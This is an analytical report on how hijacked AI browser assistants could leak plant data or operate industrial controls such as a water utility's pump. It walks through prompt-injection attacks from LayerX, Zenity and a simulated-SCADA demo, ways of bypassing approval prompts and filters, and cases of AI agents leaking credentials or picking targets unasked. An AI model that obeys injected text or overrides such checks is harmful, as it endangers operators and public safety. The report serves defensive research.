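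EMB3D, also from MITRE, covers embedded devices such as PLCs, which are small computers built into equipment. Users list a device's properties and look up the threats associated with each. Many of these threats start with a flaw in the device, and some start with a device that an attacker already controls. In *TID-309*, for instance, an attacker uses a compromised PLC to attack the engineering workstation that connects to it. The security company Claroty demonstrated this by planting a program on a PLC that infected the workstation when an engineer uploaded the program from the PLC.

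Another EMB3D entry, MITRE's *TID-322*, is much closer to the browser assistant case. It covers cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes the visitor's browser send a command to a device where the visitor is already logged in. The attack works through an honest user on an approved laptop, without a stolen password. In 2015 the Siemens S7-1200, a PLC, had a flaw of this kind that let an attacker act with the victim's permissions. A wind turbine made by XZERES had one that exposed its administrator account. The entry's evidence of real attacks comes from home routers in Brazil, where the antivirus company Avast blocked more than 4.6 million attempts in two months of 2019.

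Trail of Bits considers its attack on logged-in services functionally identical to request forgery, but the usual defense against request forgery doesn't stop it. Website developers usually put a secret code in each of their own pages and reject any request that lacks it. The same-origin policy prevents a malicious page from reading the code. But an assistant opens the real pump page and presses the real button, so its request includes the code. A PLC would therefore accept the assistant's click even if its maker had completely fixed the request forgery flaw.

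### Whether there is a gap

These differences suggest an argument that neither set of models covers a hijacked assistant at a control interface:

1. Browser models end at stolen data.
2. OT models start from an intruder or a faulty device.
3. A hijacked assistant can operate a pump with no intruder in the network and no faulty device.
4. Security controls based on these models will therefore miss it.

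The trifecta and most of the Trail of Bits demonstrations end at stolen data, but the definitions in browser threat models are broader. REV_CTX_IN covers a button press, and Meta's rule includes "change state". None of these models addresses what happens after the click, such as whether the pump restarts by itself or how long the tank will last.

The claim about OT models is also mostly true, but request forgery is a clear exception. MITRE's entry quotes a definition of the flaw as a failure to verify that a request was "intentionally provided by the user who submitted the request", which describes the problem with browser assistants well. However, EMB3D treats the flaw as a weakness in the device's web interface, and here the interface works as designed.

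The attack also needs no intruder in the usual sense. The person who wrote the forum post never logs in, steals a password or installs anything. MITRE may be starting to close this part of the gap. Its *Updates* (2026) lists new techniques focused on AI in the October release of ATT&CK, but puts them in the catalogue for office networks. The new techniques for control systems concern execution and command and control. ATT&CK largely records what attackers have done, so the lack of an entry for hijacked assistants in plants may just mean that nobody has reported a case.

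The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. A control-system engineer could reply that a hijacked assistant is one more reason to do what the standards have recommended for years, because good access control doesn't depend on who is attacking or why. If an account can view the pump page but can't operate the pump, nothing acting through that account can operate it either. MITRE's *User Account Management* recommends that only designated administrators or engineers be able to change alarm thresholds, and that plants limit which accounts can use remote services. It also suggests jump boxes, intermediate computers that all remote connections must pass through. Segmentation would keep a session at one pump station from reaching the others. MITRE also lists mechanical protection such as interlocks and rupture disks, which work whatever command arrives.

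This reply is strong, and it is right about the size of the damage. Limits on the account and the machinery apply to an assistant as much as to a thief with a password. But the on-call engineer may need to stop the pump from home at night. Least privilege can't remove a permission the job requires, so the assistant has that permission too.

David C passes on a stricter version of the principle, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger on a forum has no right to operate the pump, so an assistant that has read the stranger's post shouldn't be allowed to operate it either. The plant can't enforce this through the engineer's account, because the account's permissions stay the same whatever the assistant has read. Someone would have to separate the assistant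 from the engineer's session, either within the browser or by keeping the pump page out of that browser.

There is a gap, but it is narrower than argued. Existing controls can limit what a hijacked assistant does if the plant has put them in place. However, they are poor at detecting a hijacked assistant and can't distinguish it from an engineer who needs the same permissions.

### Five cases at the waterworks

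An assistant can also cause trouble without an attacker. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) calls the underlying problem "shadow AI access", where an AI tool uses a person's legitimate permissions but nobody oversees the tool. Plant managers who haven't installed AI often say it hasn't reached their control systems, but Cyolo says they should ask what the device running the AI can already reach.

Jennifer Tullman-Botzer, who wrote the article, is director of content marketing at Cyolo, which sells access-control products for industrial sites. The article recommends better access control. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* makes the same case in nearly the same words, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

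The article's evidence consists of two invented scenarios. In the first, an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes large unused files, including archived production records on a shared plant drive. In the second, a technician loses the connection to a remote engineering system and asks an agent for help. The agent recommends undoing a recent software update, which restores the connection but reopens a serious security hole. Only the first scenario illustrates shadow access. The second is about bad advice, because the technician removed the update herself and could have been told to do so by a chatbot with no system access.

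Even so, the basic point about inherited permissions follows from how sessions work, not from the scenarios or Cyolo's motives. Cyolo has not shown that any assistant has made a harmful mistake in a plant, or how often such mistakes happen.

The table compares this case with four kinds of attack. The worst results assume that the assistant can act, the pump page is open and the engineer's account can operate the pump.

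| Case | What the attacker can do | Boundary crossed | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web page | Post text, without choosing who reads it or when | From the public internet into the chat, then into the pump page | The assistant stops a pump or changes a setting |
| Email sender | Send text to a chosen engineer at a chosen time | From the mailbox into the chat, then into files, the portal or the pump page | Theft of network drawings, or a stopped pump at a bad moment |
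| Compromised supplier | Alter genuine manuals, tickets and firmware, and perhaps use the supplier's remote access | The plant's trust in the supplier | Harmful firmware in the PLC, or a dangerous procedure that staff follow |
| Malicious extension | Run code in the browser, change pages and in some products command the assistant | The separation between extensions, web pages and the assistant | False readings on the pump page while the extension presses its buttons |
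| Assistant error | Nothing, since there is no attacker | None, because the engineer's permissions allow every action | The wrong pump stops, or plant records disappear |

The amount of risk the assistant adds varies by row. Even without an assistant, a compromised supplier can send the waterworks bad firmware, and a malicious extension can operate the pump page.

Without an assistant, a stranger's text on a public web page or in an email can affect the pump only if it deceives a person or exploits a software flaw. An assistant that can act and follows injected text removes that requirement. Email looks more dangerous than the web page for a particular water utility, because the sender can look up who works there and keep trying.

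Assistant error may well be the most common case, because it requires no malice. It is also the hardest to fit into the models, since each one starts with an attacker, whereas in this case every action is authorised. However, errors are not aimed at causing damage, and an engineer who is watching can often undo a wrong click.

### Attackers who use AI themselves

AI played a different role in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, where it was the attacker's tool. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an unknown attacker used commercial AI tools, mainly Claude, to plan and carry out much of the operation, including writing a 17,000-line script. The AI picked out a SCADA interface as a valuable target, although the attacker hadn't asked it to look for control systems. It then tried common passwords on the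 interface but failed to get in. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* identifies the victim as a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area and adds that the attacker used OpenAI's GPT models for analysis.

The AI in this case followed the attacker's instructions and didn't need to hijack anything at the utility, so banning assistants from every browser there would have made no difference. The same is true of the tests in Jones (2026). *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* describes how Claude helped with attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use. These cases are evidence that AI makes intruders more capable, which OT threat models already allow for, but not about the risk from an engineer's own assistant. An attacker could, however, use the same tools to write more convincing prompt injections.

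## How plant data can leave through the assistant

An attacker who wants to do more than stop the pump has to know how the plant works, and the engineer's browser can reach much of that information. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, which agencies from eight other countries co-signed, warns that intruders often don't need to enter the control network to get all the plant data they want. Engineers email files to outside experts, suppliers and consultants keep copies, and staff save documents on laptops and in cloud storage. An assistant connected to the engineer's mail and files can search many of those copies at once.

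### What the engineer's browser can expose

| Data | Where the engineer meets it | How it helps someone plan an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network drawings | Email attachments, shared files | They show which machines connect to both the office and the plant, and so the route to the PLC |
| Controller projects (a PLC's program and settings) | Support tickets, shared files | They show which memory address works which pump, and which limits the program enforces |
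| Alarm histories | Historian dashboard, exported spreadsheets | They show which conditions stop the process, and how far a value can drift before staff get a warning |
| Remote-access credentials | Emails, saved passwords, the portal's login page | They let the attacker log in as a member of staff |
| Supplier correspondence | Webmail, ticket system | It gives equipment versions, visit dates and names, which make a fake email convincing |

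The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a circuit breaker at address 1250. An intruder on the plant network who doesn't know what the addresses refer to sees only numbered memory locations. With the controller project, the intruder knows which location to change and can test the attack on a PLC of the same model before trying it at the waterworks.

The Centre expects engineering data of this kind to stay the same for at least five years, and perhaps for 20 or more, so a leaked copy stays useful for a long time. A utility can cancel a stolen password the same day, but it won't rebuild a pump station because a drawing of it has leaked. Live readings such as pressures lose their value sooner, though they can still show how the control system behaves.

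Intruders already look for these files. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the company's annual report on industrial security, describes two groups that do, which Dragos calls AZURITE and VOLTZITE. AZURITE takes alarm data and configuration files and targets engineering workstations. VOLTZITE extracted the same kinds of data and investigated which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown. Of all the incidents Dragos has responded to, 73% involved compromised credentials for a jump host or a VPN, an encrypted connection into a company's network. Dragos' clients aren't a random sample of plants, however. The two groups' activity is good evidence that attackers want plant data, but it doesn't show that assistants leak it, because Dragos describes the groups as breaking into workstations and network devices, not hijacking browser assistants.

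Plant data can leave through an assistant in three ways. In normal operation, the assistant sends page content to the company that runs the model. It can also copy data from one website to another by mistake. Finally, an attacker can trick it into sending data to someone outside without authorisation, which is called exfiltration.

### What the provider receives

Plant data can leave through normal use of the assistant, without a malfunction or an attack. When the engineer opens the pump page and asks why an alarm is flashing, the assistant usually sends the page's contents, including the tank level and the pump's name, to the provider's computers. It may also send the page's address.

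In a notice updated in August, Google (2026) lists screen content and page addresses among the data it collects through Gemini. When Gemini uses a remote browser, which runs somewhere other than the user's laptop, the list also includes page content, screen captures and cookies containing login information. Such a cookie can keep a session open, so it is about as sensitive as a password until the session ends.

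The type of account affects what Google may do with the data. For organisations with a qualifying edition of Workspace, Google's *Gemini in Chrome* rules out using prompts or the content of the current tab to train AI models, as well as human review without permission. Other users come under different terms. In a notice dated May, Google (2026) told users of its Gemini apps that it still processes their chats after they switch off activity saving, partly to protect Google and the public, and that human reviewers may help with this. An engineer who opens the pump page under a personal account may therefore give the utility's data weaker protection than a colleague using a company account in the same browser.

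Such promises can cover some concerns and miss others, as OpenAI's did for its Atlas browser. OpenAI didn't train its models on pages that people browsed in Atlas unless they opted in, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, and it never trained on business customers' content. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told administrators that the company's SOC 2 and ISO attestations, which are outside audits of security practices, didn't cover the browser, and that a customer's existing controls for ChatGPT didn't automatically apply to it. An engineer who used Atlas at work before its retirement may still have stored memories of pages to delete, because deleting ChatGPT conversations doesn't remove them, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* explains.

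How serious this disclosure is depends on what the provider already holds. If the utility keeps its mail and drawings in Google Workspace, Gemini discloses little new to Google by reading a drawing there. Reading the pump page is more serious, because its readings may never have gone beyond the plant's network and the engineer's screen before.

### Which addresses count as one website

Copying between websites is harder to judge, because the same-origin policy is supposed to keep websites apart. The policy uses the idea of an origin, which consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name, and the port, a number that tells the receiving computer which of its services the request is for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as

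o(*w*) = (scheme(*w*), host(*w*), port(*w*))

Two pages have the same origin only if all three parts match. Suppose the waterworks' remote-access portal shows pump 3 at `https://portal.waterworks.example/pumps/3`. The address gives no port, so the browser uses 443, the default for https.

| Address compared with the pump 3 page | What differs | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://portal.waterworks.example/alarms` | Only the path after the host name | Yes |
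| `http://portal.waterworks.example/pumps/3` | Scheme, and so the default port (80) | No |
| `https://waterworks.example/pumps/3` | Host name | No |
| `https://portal.waterworks.example:8443/pumps/3` | Port | No |

Under the policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington, this comparison determines what a script may read. A script on the pump supplier's forum can't read the portal's alarm list, even when both pages are open. The policy doesn't restrict the user, so the engineer can still decide to share the alarm list by pasting it into the forum.

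### How an assistant gets around the policy

The assistant can carry plant data from the portal to the forum without violating the browser's same-origin policy. Suppose the engineer asks it to summarise the alarm list in the portal and, ten minutes later, to draft a forum post about a noisy pump. The alarm list is still in the conversation, which the model receives again with each new request, so the model could put some of it in the post. The browser would not block this, because the engineer's login lets the assistant read the portal, anyone with an account may type in the forum, and no script on the forum has read anything from the portal. Trail of Bits' classes CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN cover the two halves of this transfer.

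Some products allow this much more easily than others. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers in January and February. Their main test used an iframe, which displays one web page inside another. When asked to summarise the outer page, Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet also read the inner page, even if it came from a different origin. Copilot in Edge did not seem to detect the frames but read the user's other open tabs without asking. Atlas and Claude could read a password displayed only as dots.

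An assistant's memory can also combine information from different origins. The researchers had built test pages on which a fictional Alice named animals she liked. Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet for all of Alice's animals, and it listed seven, citing "past conversations and pages you visited". An assistant could presumably compile information about pump stations in the same way.

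Roesner and Kohlbrenner actually stole data only on Atlas, where theft worked in both directions between the outer page and the inner one. They found that Gemini, Claude and Comet had the access needed for theft, but they had no working prompt injection for these assistants and didn't try to develop a sophisticated one. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection. The report did lack one, but that is a poor reason to ignore it. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

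An assistant can also give data away with no attacker involved. *Phishing the agent*, by the login-security company Okta, describes a test in which an AI agent filling in a pie shop's inquiry form put all its stored passwords and access keys in the email field, although nobody had asked for them. Okta used a small model without the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would do this.

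### Fifty combinations of websites

Wang and colleagues, from Duke, Stanford and Berkeley, built the SOPBench benchmark in June 2026 to measure such transfers. It pairs ten categories of website that hold private data with five sites where the data could end up, for 50 combinations. The sources are online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, personnel portals, document workspaces, insurers and pharmacies, and the destinations are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. To avoid exposing real people's data, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate imitation pages. They also included a few saved copies of real pages.

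Each attack had two stages. First the user asked the assistant to do an ordinary task that involved private data on the source page. Then the user moved to the destination page and asked for another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. An attacker had planted text on that page telling the assistant to include the private data. The researchers counted a violation only if the assistant wrote the exact data the attacker wanted, so a leak in different words didn't count.

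The researchers tested five browsers with six models in total. VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research systems, BrowserOS is an open-source browser, and Comet and Atlas are commercial products. The researchers ran each combination 100 times for the first three, but only three times for Comet and Atlas because they had to operate those by hand.

Across all 50 combinations, Atlas had 99 violations in 150 runs, or 66%. Comet's rate was between 61% and 67%, depending on whether it used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Three runs per combination are too few to compare pairs of websites, but 150 are enough to show that the problem was common in both products.

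The assistants leaked data by far the most often through Google Forms, in 116 of 120 runs on the two commercial browsers. The attacker controlled the whole form, but could only post a comment on Reddit or an issue on GitHub. A form also gives the assistant a reason to type in personal details. An attacker could target the waterworks engineer with a fake supplier's inquiry form, which seems a more practical trap than a forum comment.

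Attackers can succeed more often by repeatedly revising the planted text. Besides handwritten attacks, the researchers tested an automated method on the three open-source browsers. One model repeatedly rewrote the planted text, and another scored the results. With BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 and Reddit as the destination, the average violation rate rose from 20% to 54%.

BrowserOS can leak private data even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a source page in an iframe on a destination page and had the user ask BrowserOS to summarise everything and write the summary in a text box. It copied private data from the inner page every time, with all three models tested. It leaked nothing when the user visited the two pages one after the other and nobody had planted any text.

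The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the user had asked for a summary of the whole page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that most modern websites either refuse to load inside another site's frame or show no private data there because the browser withholds the login cookies. An old controller's web page might lack these protections. Still, an engineer who moves from the portal to a forum is in a situation much closer to the test that found no leaks. On this evidence, accidental copying between separate pages is a minor risk compared with theft.

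### Labelling data by where it came from

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. SOPGuard records the origin of each piece of data and checks that record before the assistant writes anything on a page.

Suppose the assistant reads the tank level in the portal and the pump's flow rate on the supplier's website. SOPGuard stores each figure with its origin as a label. The engineer then asks how long the pump will take to fill the tank. The answer appears on neither page, so SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used and gives the answer all of their labels:

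O(answer) = O(tank level) ∪ O(flow rate) = {portal, supplier}

If the assistant now tries to type the answer into a form on the supplier's site, SOPGuard compares the labels with that site's origin. The label "Portal" doesn't match, so SOPGuard pauses and shows the engineer a warning with buttons to approve or deny. If the engineer approves, the transfer counts as authorised by a person, like copying and pasting by hand.

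A simpler design would label every answer with every site in the conversation, but it would constantly raise false alarms. SOPGuard instead relies on the model to identify its own sources correctly. To test how well models do this, the researchers had people work out the right labels for 100 test cases at each of five difficulty levels, from two origins to ten. They divided the number of labels that appeared in both the model's set and the people's set by the number that appeared in either, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every level. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse, and the researchers warn that SOPGuard may not work well with weak models.

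SOPGuard cut violations on the benchmark to zero, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. In one set of tests with GPT-5.4, the average rose from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds. The extra calls to the model also cost money, though the researchers don't say how much. They found no significant drop in the number of tasks completed, but on the three general benchmarks BrowserOS completed only 16% to 53% of tasks even without SOPGuard.

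They also tried the more obvious defence of scanning the destination page for planted instructions, but none of the five detection programs they tested worked reliably. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the harmless ones. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages.

The zero result assumes that users don't approve a theft when the warning appears, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people overlooked warnings or grew tired of them. The result also may not hold against an attacker who knows about SOPGuard and tries to make the model mislabel the data as coming from the attacker's own page. In 100 sampled cases, handwritten attacks of this kind had almost no effect, and automated ones raised the violation rate slightly. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist.

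### What SOPBench leaves out

SOPBench contains no control interface, engineering drawing or supplier portal. Its email and document pages are the closest to what a utility has. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data from both to Google Forms in every run, but the data consisted of items like names, addresses and booking references. These are easier to copy than a useful part of a controller project, which may be a large file in a format that only the PLC maker's software can open.

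The benchmark also tests only leaks through text that the assistant writes on a page. Trail of Bits showed that an assistant can leak data by adding it to a web address or a search query, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing SOPGuard against either method. A check on the origin of text wouldn't block a click on "Stop", because the click carries no text from another site.

Origins can also be too broad. Google Docs and Google Forms both use the address `docs.google.com`, so under the definition above, a utility's private document and a stranger's form have the same origin. SOPGuard's rule, if applied strictly, would let the assistant copy text from one to the other without a warning. A supplier's ticket system has the same weakness if it puts every customer's messages under one address.

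The choice of products also limits the findings. OpenAI has retired Atlas, and the researchers didn't test Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge or Claude in Chrome, which a utility is more likely to have. In every attack they ran, the user had already shown the private data to the assistant. An engineer could avoid that by starting a new conversation before visiting an unfamiliar site. Another attack from the same month doesn't depend on earlier browsing, because the attacker's page instructs the assistant to fetch the data.

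### BioShocking

LayerX, a browser-security company, called this attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero has been brainwashed. It worked on Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, and three smaller browsers called Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

The user opens the attacker's page and asks the assistant to solve a puzzle there. The puzzle is 2 + 2, but the game rejects 4. The assistant works out that the accepted answer is 5 and learns that wrong answers are acceptable here. It then has to open an address ending in "/code" and copy the contents of a text box. The address redirects to the GitHub repository of the user's employer, where the user is logged in, and the text box contains credentials for SSH, a common way to log in to remote computers. The assistant copies them and enters them in the game as an answer, which gives them to the attacker. None of the six assistants recognised this as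 a breach of its safety rules.

LayerX reported the problem to OpenAI, Perplexity and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma in October 2025, and to Anthropic in January 2026. It says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied, and Anthropic's patch failed. These descriptions all come from LayerX. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) repeats them and mentions contacting the makers, but includes no answers from them.

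LayerX sells defenses against this kind of attack. Its demonstration used a plain text file in a test repository and showed that the theft was possible on all six products. LayerX gives no number of attempts or success rate, so we can't tell how reliable the attack was. An engineer at work is unlikely to ask an assistant to play a game on a stranger's website. A fake supplier's training quiz might be more tempting, though LayerX didn't test one.

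For a utility, the redirect is the most worrying part. LayerX warns that it could point to anything the user is logged in to, including internal tools. At the waterworks, that could be the ticket system or the remote-access portal, and stolen SSH credentials might let an attacker into a jump host. SOPGuard should in principle catch the assistant typing the credentials into the game, because they would carry GitHub's label.

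### Extensions that copy conversations

A thief who can read an engineer's conversations with an AI model can take any plant data in them without having to trick the model. Microsoft investigated browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and secretly copied what people typed into ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with the replies. The extensions were reportedly installed about 900,000 times. Microsoft's security software detected their activity in more than 20,000 organisations, but Microsoft doesn't say whether any of them ran industrial plants.

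The extensions were in the official Chrome Web Store, where Edge users could also install them. They recorded nearly every web address the user visited and excerpts from AI conversations, stored them on the computer and regularly uploaded them to the attacker's servers. The uploads looked like ordinary web traffic to network monitoring. Users could switch the collection off at first, but later updates switched it back on.

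The web addresses may be as useful to an attacker as the conversations. Microsoft found that the extensions recorded full addresses, including those of internal sites. If the engineer had opened the pump page, the attacker could have learned from its address where the PLC sits on the plant's network and which pump it runs. An intruder would still need a way in, but would have less searching to do later.

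The stolen excerpts came from chatbots on web pages, not from side panels such as Gemini in Chrome, and the theft involved no prompt injection. A malicious extension could have collected the addresses of internal pages long before AI assistants existed. Chatbot conversations are a newer and valuable target, because an engineer asking about a fault may describe the equipment, its settings and the problem in a single message. Microsoft also saw AI browsers download these extensions without the user's explicit approval.

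## From a hijacked assistant to a physical process

Plant data helps an attacker prepare, but nothing happens to the water until a command reaches the pump. Leaving aside false answers that an engineer types in by hand, a hijacked assistant can deliver that command only if five premises hold:

1. Reach: the device running the assistant can open a control interface.
2. Permission: the session there may change values as well as display them.
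3. Exposure: text from an attacker reaches the assistant while it can use that session.
4. Obedience: the model follows the text and manages to carry out the action.
5. Acceptance: the control system executes the command, and no interlock or person stops it.

An interlock is a device or piece of control logic that blocks an action when conditions aren't safe. For example, it might keep a pump from running while its inlet valve is closed.

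The chance of the process changing is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier premises hold (the bar means "given"):

Pr(change) = Pr(reach) × Pr(permission | reach) × Pr(exposure | reach and permission) × Pr(obedience | all of these) × Pr(acceptance | all of these)

If every factor were one half, the product would be 1 in 32, or about 3%, but nobody has measured the real values. For a single laptop, reach and permission are fixed by how the utility has set it up. The waterworks engineer on call has a laptop that opens the pump page and an account that can stop the pump. With those two factors certain and the other three still at one half, the product is 1 in 8. The argument is therefore much weaker for industry as a whole than for people who do this engineer's kind of work.

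### Controllers with web pages

The best evidence that a browser session can move machinery comes from malware that Pickren and colleagues built for the web servers inside PLCs. A plant can customise the pages on these servers, and the malware is JavaScript added to such a page. The PLC only stores the code, which runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page, whether on a wall panel, a tablet or the engineering workstation. The code then sends commands through the PLC's own web interface, and the PLC accepts them because the browser is already logged in. This lets the malware falsify sensor readings, disable safety alarms and move actuators.

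Earlier PLC malware infected the control program or the firmware, the built-in software underneath it. An attacker had to write the malware for a particular PLC model, and it ran on industrial networks with no internet connection, so it could not contact the attacker. Web-based malware runs in ordinary browsers, so it does not have to be written for one model, and some of those browsers can contact the attacker.

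The researchers used a prototype called IronSpider to carry out an attack modelled on Stuxnet, the worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plants in 2010. The new attack exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used PLC, and the vendor has since fixed them. The researchers also found a way to infect each of six PLC models, whose makers hold over 80% of the world market. Infecting a WAGO and a Siemens model only required someone inside the plant to view a malicious website. Three other models required access to the plant's network, and the Mitsubishi model required someone to insert a memory card.

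In a much simpler real case from 2025, intruders got into a weakly protected web control panel at the Lake Risevatnet dam in Norway and held a valve open for four hours. The extra water caused no reported damage.

IronSpider was ordinary code and people operated the valve, so neither case involved an AI assistant. Both still support the premises about reach and permission, because a browser session was enough to command equipment and the attackers never had to alter the controller's program. An assistant working in the engineer's browser has the same kind of session.

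The best objection to the idea that a hijacked assistant could reach control equipment is that most of this equipment has no internet connection. Even the infections by website required someone to open the attacker's page from inside the industrial levels of the network, on a machine that could reach both the industrial network and the internet. A browser assistant usually needs such a machine too, because its model runs on the provider's computers. Gemini in Chrome, for example, can't run on a wall panel on an isolated network.

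This objection applies to most of the screens in a well-segmented plant, but not to the engineer's laptop, which has an internet connection for email and a path to the pump through the remote-access portal. The number of such laptops is unknown.

The assistant can also do less than an intruder on the network. Pickren and colleagues point out that browsers let websites use only web protocols, so a web page can't exploit flaws in the PLC's other services, such as Modbus, an industrial protocol for reading and writing values. An assistant confined to the browser can do only what the PLC's web pages allow, but those pages now handle nearly all PLC operations, including control of the process.

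If people who only need to look at the pump page have view-only accounts, an assistant hijacked in their browser won't have permission to operate the pump. The on-call engineer needs to operate it, so an assistant hijacked in the engineer's browser would still have that permission.

### From an email to other accounts

An engineer can keep strangers' text away from the assistant by reading forums and email in a different browser from the one they use for the pump page. If they use one browser for everything, ordinary requests can expose the assistant to that text. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes how the attacks the company showed at Black Hat in August 2026 spread from ordinary content into the user's other accounts. The name comes from ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message tricks a person into pasting a harmful command into their own computer, whereas PleaseFix attacks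 trick the assistant.

In one attack, the victim asked Claude in Chrome to summarise recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. Claude ran the researchers' code in the browser, and the code copied the Gmail inbox to their server and shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with them. The researchers then took over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts by requesting login codes or password resets and reading the confirmation emails. Zenity didn't attack any industrial portal, but a portal that sends password resets to the same mailbox would presumably be vulnerable too, unless it also required a second check, such as a code from the engineer's phone.

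Claude's extension includes a tool that runs JavaScript in any open page, with the user's login. Pickren and colleagues had to plant their code in the PLC's web pages first, but if Claude's tool worked on the pump page, an attacker could run similar code there without infecting the PLC. The code could call the controller's functions directly, so the model wouldn't need to interpret the screen. Nobody appears to have tried this on a PLC.

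Another of Zenity's attacks came closer to physical sabotage. The researchers planted false entries in the browser's history, which the assistant later treated as facts about the user. Gemini then deleted live servers in the victim's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Like a pump page, the AWS console is a web page from which a logged-in person can shut down something that is running.

The planted entries stay until the user clears the history, so starting a new conversation doesn't remove them. An engineer who visits a malicious page on Monday and opens the pump page on Friday may therefore still have an exposed assistant.

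Assistants can also reach programs on the user's own computer. Developer tools and databases often have web pages at localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself, and these pages tend to give access to whoever opens them. Zenity used such tools to run commands on the victim's machine through Comet and Gemini. In Edge, the assistant corrupted a whole database through the database's administration page. Running commands on an engineering workstation would be worse than a click on the pump page, because the attacker would no longer be limited to web protocols and could contact the PLC's other services.

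A hijacked assistant's reach varies by product. Atlas had no access to localhost or the user's files, according to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*. Zenity found that Gemini and Edge had blocks on localhost pages, but that these were easy to get around. The abstract for *PleaseFix*, a conference talk by Zenity's Michael Bargury (2026), calls the two products' localhost access "untethered", which is a slight exaggeration.

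Zenity sells security for AI agents, so independent evidence is useful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated only data theft, but they also found the conditions for "cross-origin action forgery", in which a page on one site gets the assistant to act on another. They warn particularly against Claude's extension because it can insert code into web pages. Their work supports Zenity's account of what these assistants can access, but it doesn't confirm the full attacks.

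All of Zenity's targets were office accounts, consumer services or programs on a computer, and its reports give no success rates. The reports make exposure very plausible for an engineer who does everything in one browser, but they don't establish how often an attack would reach the pump page.

### How approval prompts performed

Zenity's attacks on Claude worked even in the mode that asks before acting. In this mode, Claude presents a plan that includes the websites it wants to use, and the user approves it. The tool that runs code didn't need this approval. The researchers reached Google Drive by hiding instructions that made Claude add Drive to the plan. The victim approved the plan because reading emails and helping with Drive sounded reasonable.

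This contradicts Zenity's advertising, which describes every attack as requiring "zero human intervention". A person did intervene in the Drive attack but had no good reason to refuse. An engineer who had asked for help with a pump fault might be even less suspicious of a plan that included the pump page.

OpenAI instructed the model in Atlas to get the user's confirmation before sending a message, but the confirmation prompt never appeared. Zenity Labs had written its attack text in the user's voice and included a false statement that the user had already confirmed. Atlas then messaged every contact in the victim's WhatsApp account while its display still marked the site as sensitive. Zenity Labs first had to get past several filters meant to detect suspicious pages or actions.

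Atlas's code prevented the assistant from pressing the final purchase button on Amazon, and the researchers gave up trying to make it do so after a couple of days. Instead they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. The researchers also got past Perplexity's fixed block on opening local files twice, by writing the file addresses in slightly different forms.

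A browser maker can recognise Amazon's purchase button because so many people use it, but is unlikely to recognise the "Stop" button on a small utility's pump page. The engineer would therefore probably depend on the model's judgement and the general approval prompt.

OpenAI acknowledged the risks in February 2026 but issued no patch, and it has since retired Atlas. Anthropic closed Zenity's first report and told Zenity that the second, which described the account takeovers, was ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic classified the findings as "informative". Zenity maintains that the weaknesses persist.

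Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company has made Claude substantially more resistant to injection since November 2025. Detectors scan the content that Claude reads, and another check verifies actions before they run. These defenses go beyond the safety training that Bargury calls the main protection in these browsers. Zenity reported its attacks in December 2025 and January 2026, so they may work less often today, but neither company has published a rerun of them.

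### Two tests with a simulated pump

Two demonstrations from 2025 come much closer to a plant. In July, for *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to a mock-up of WinCC, Siemens' SCADA software. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model tools. One tool could write values directly to the mock-up.

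In the scenario, an engineer receives an email with a PDF attached and asks Claude to summarise it. The PDF appears to be a request for a pay rise but also contains hidden instructions. In the test, Claude, running the Sonnet 4 model, wrote the summary and then switched on the pump. This changed one value in a simulation, and the damaged machines in the blogger's account are only part of the story.

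The attack succeeded largely because of standing approval. Claude Desktop would normally have asked before using the tool, but the engineer in the scenario had grown tired of the prompts and earlier clicked "always accept". A prompt to switch on a pump while summarising a salary letter would have looked absurd, and most engineers would surely have refused it. An approval prompt would therefore have been more likely to stop this attack than Zenity's attack on Google Drive, where the request fitted the task.

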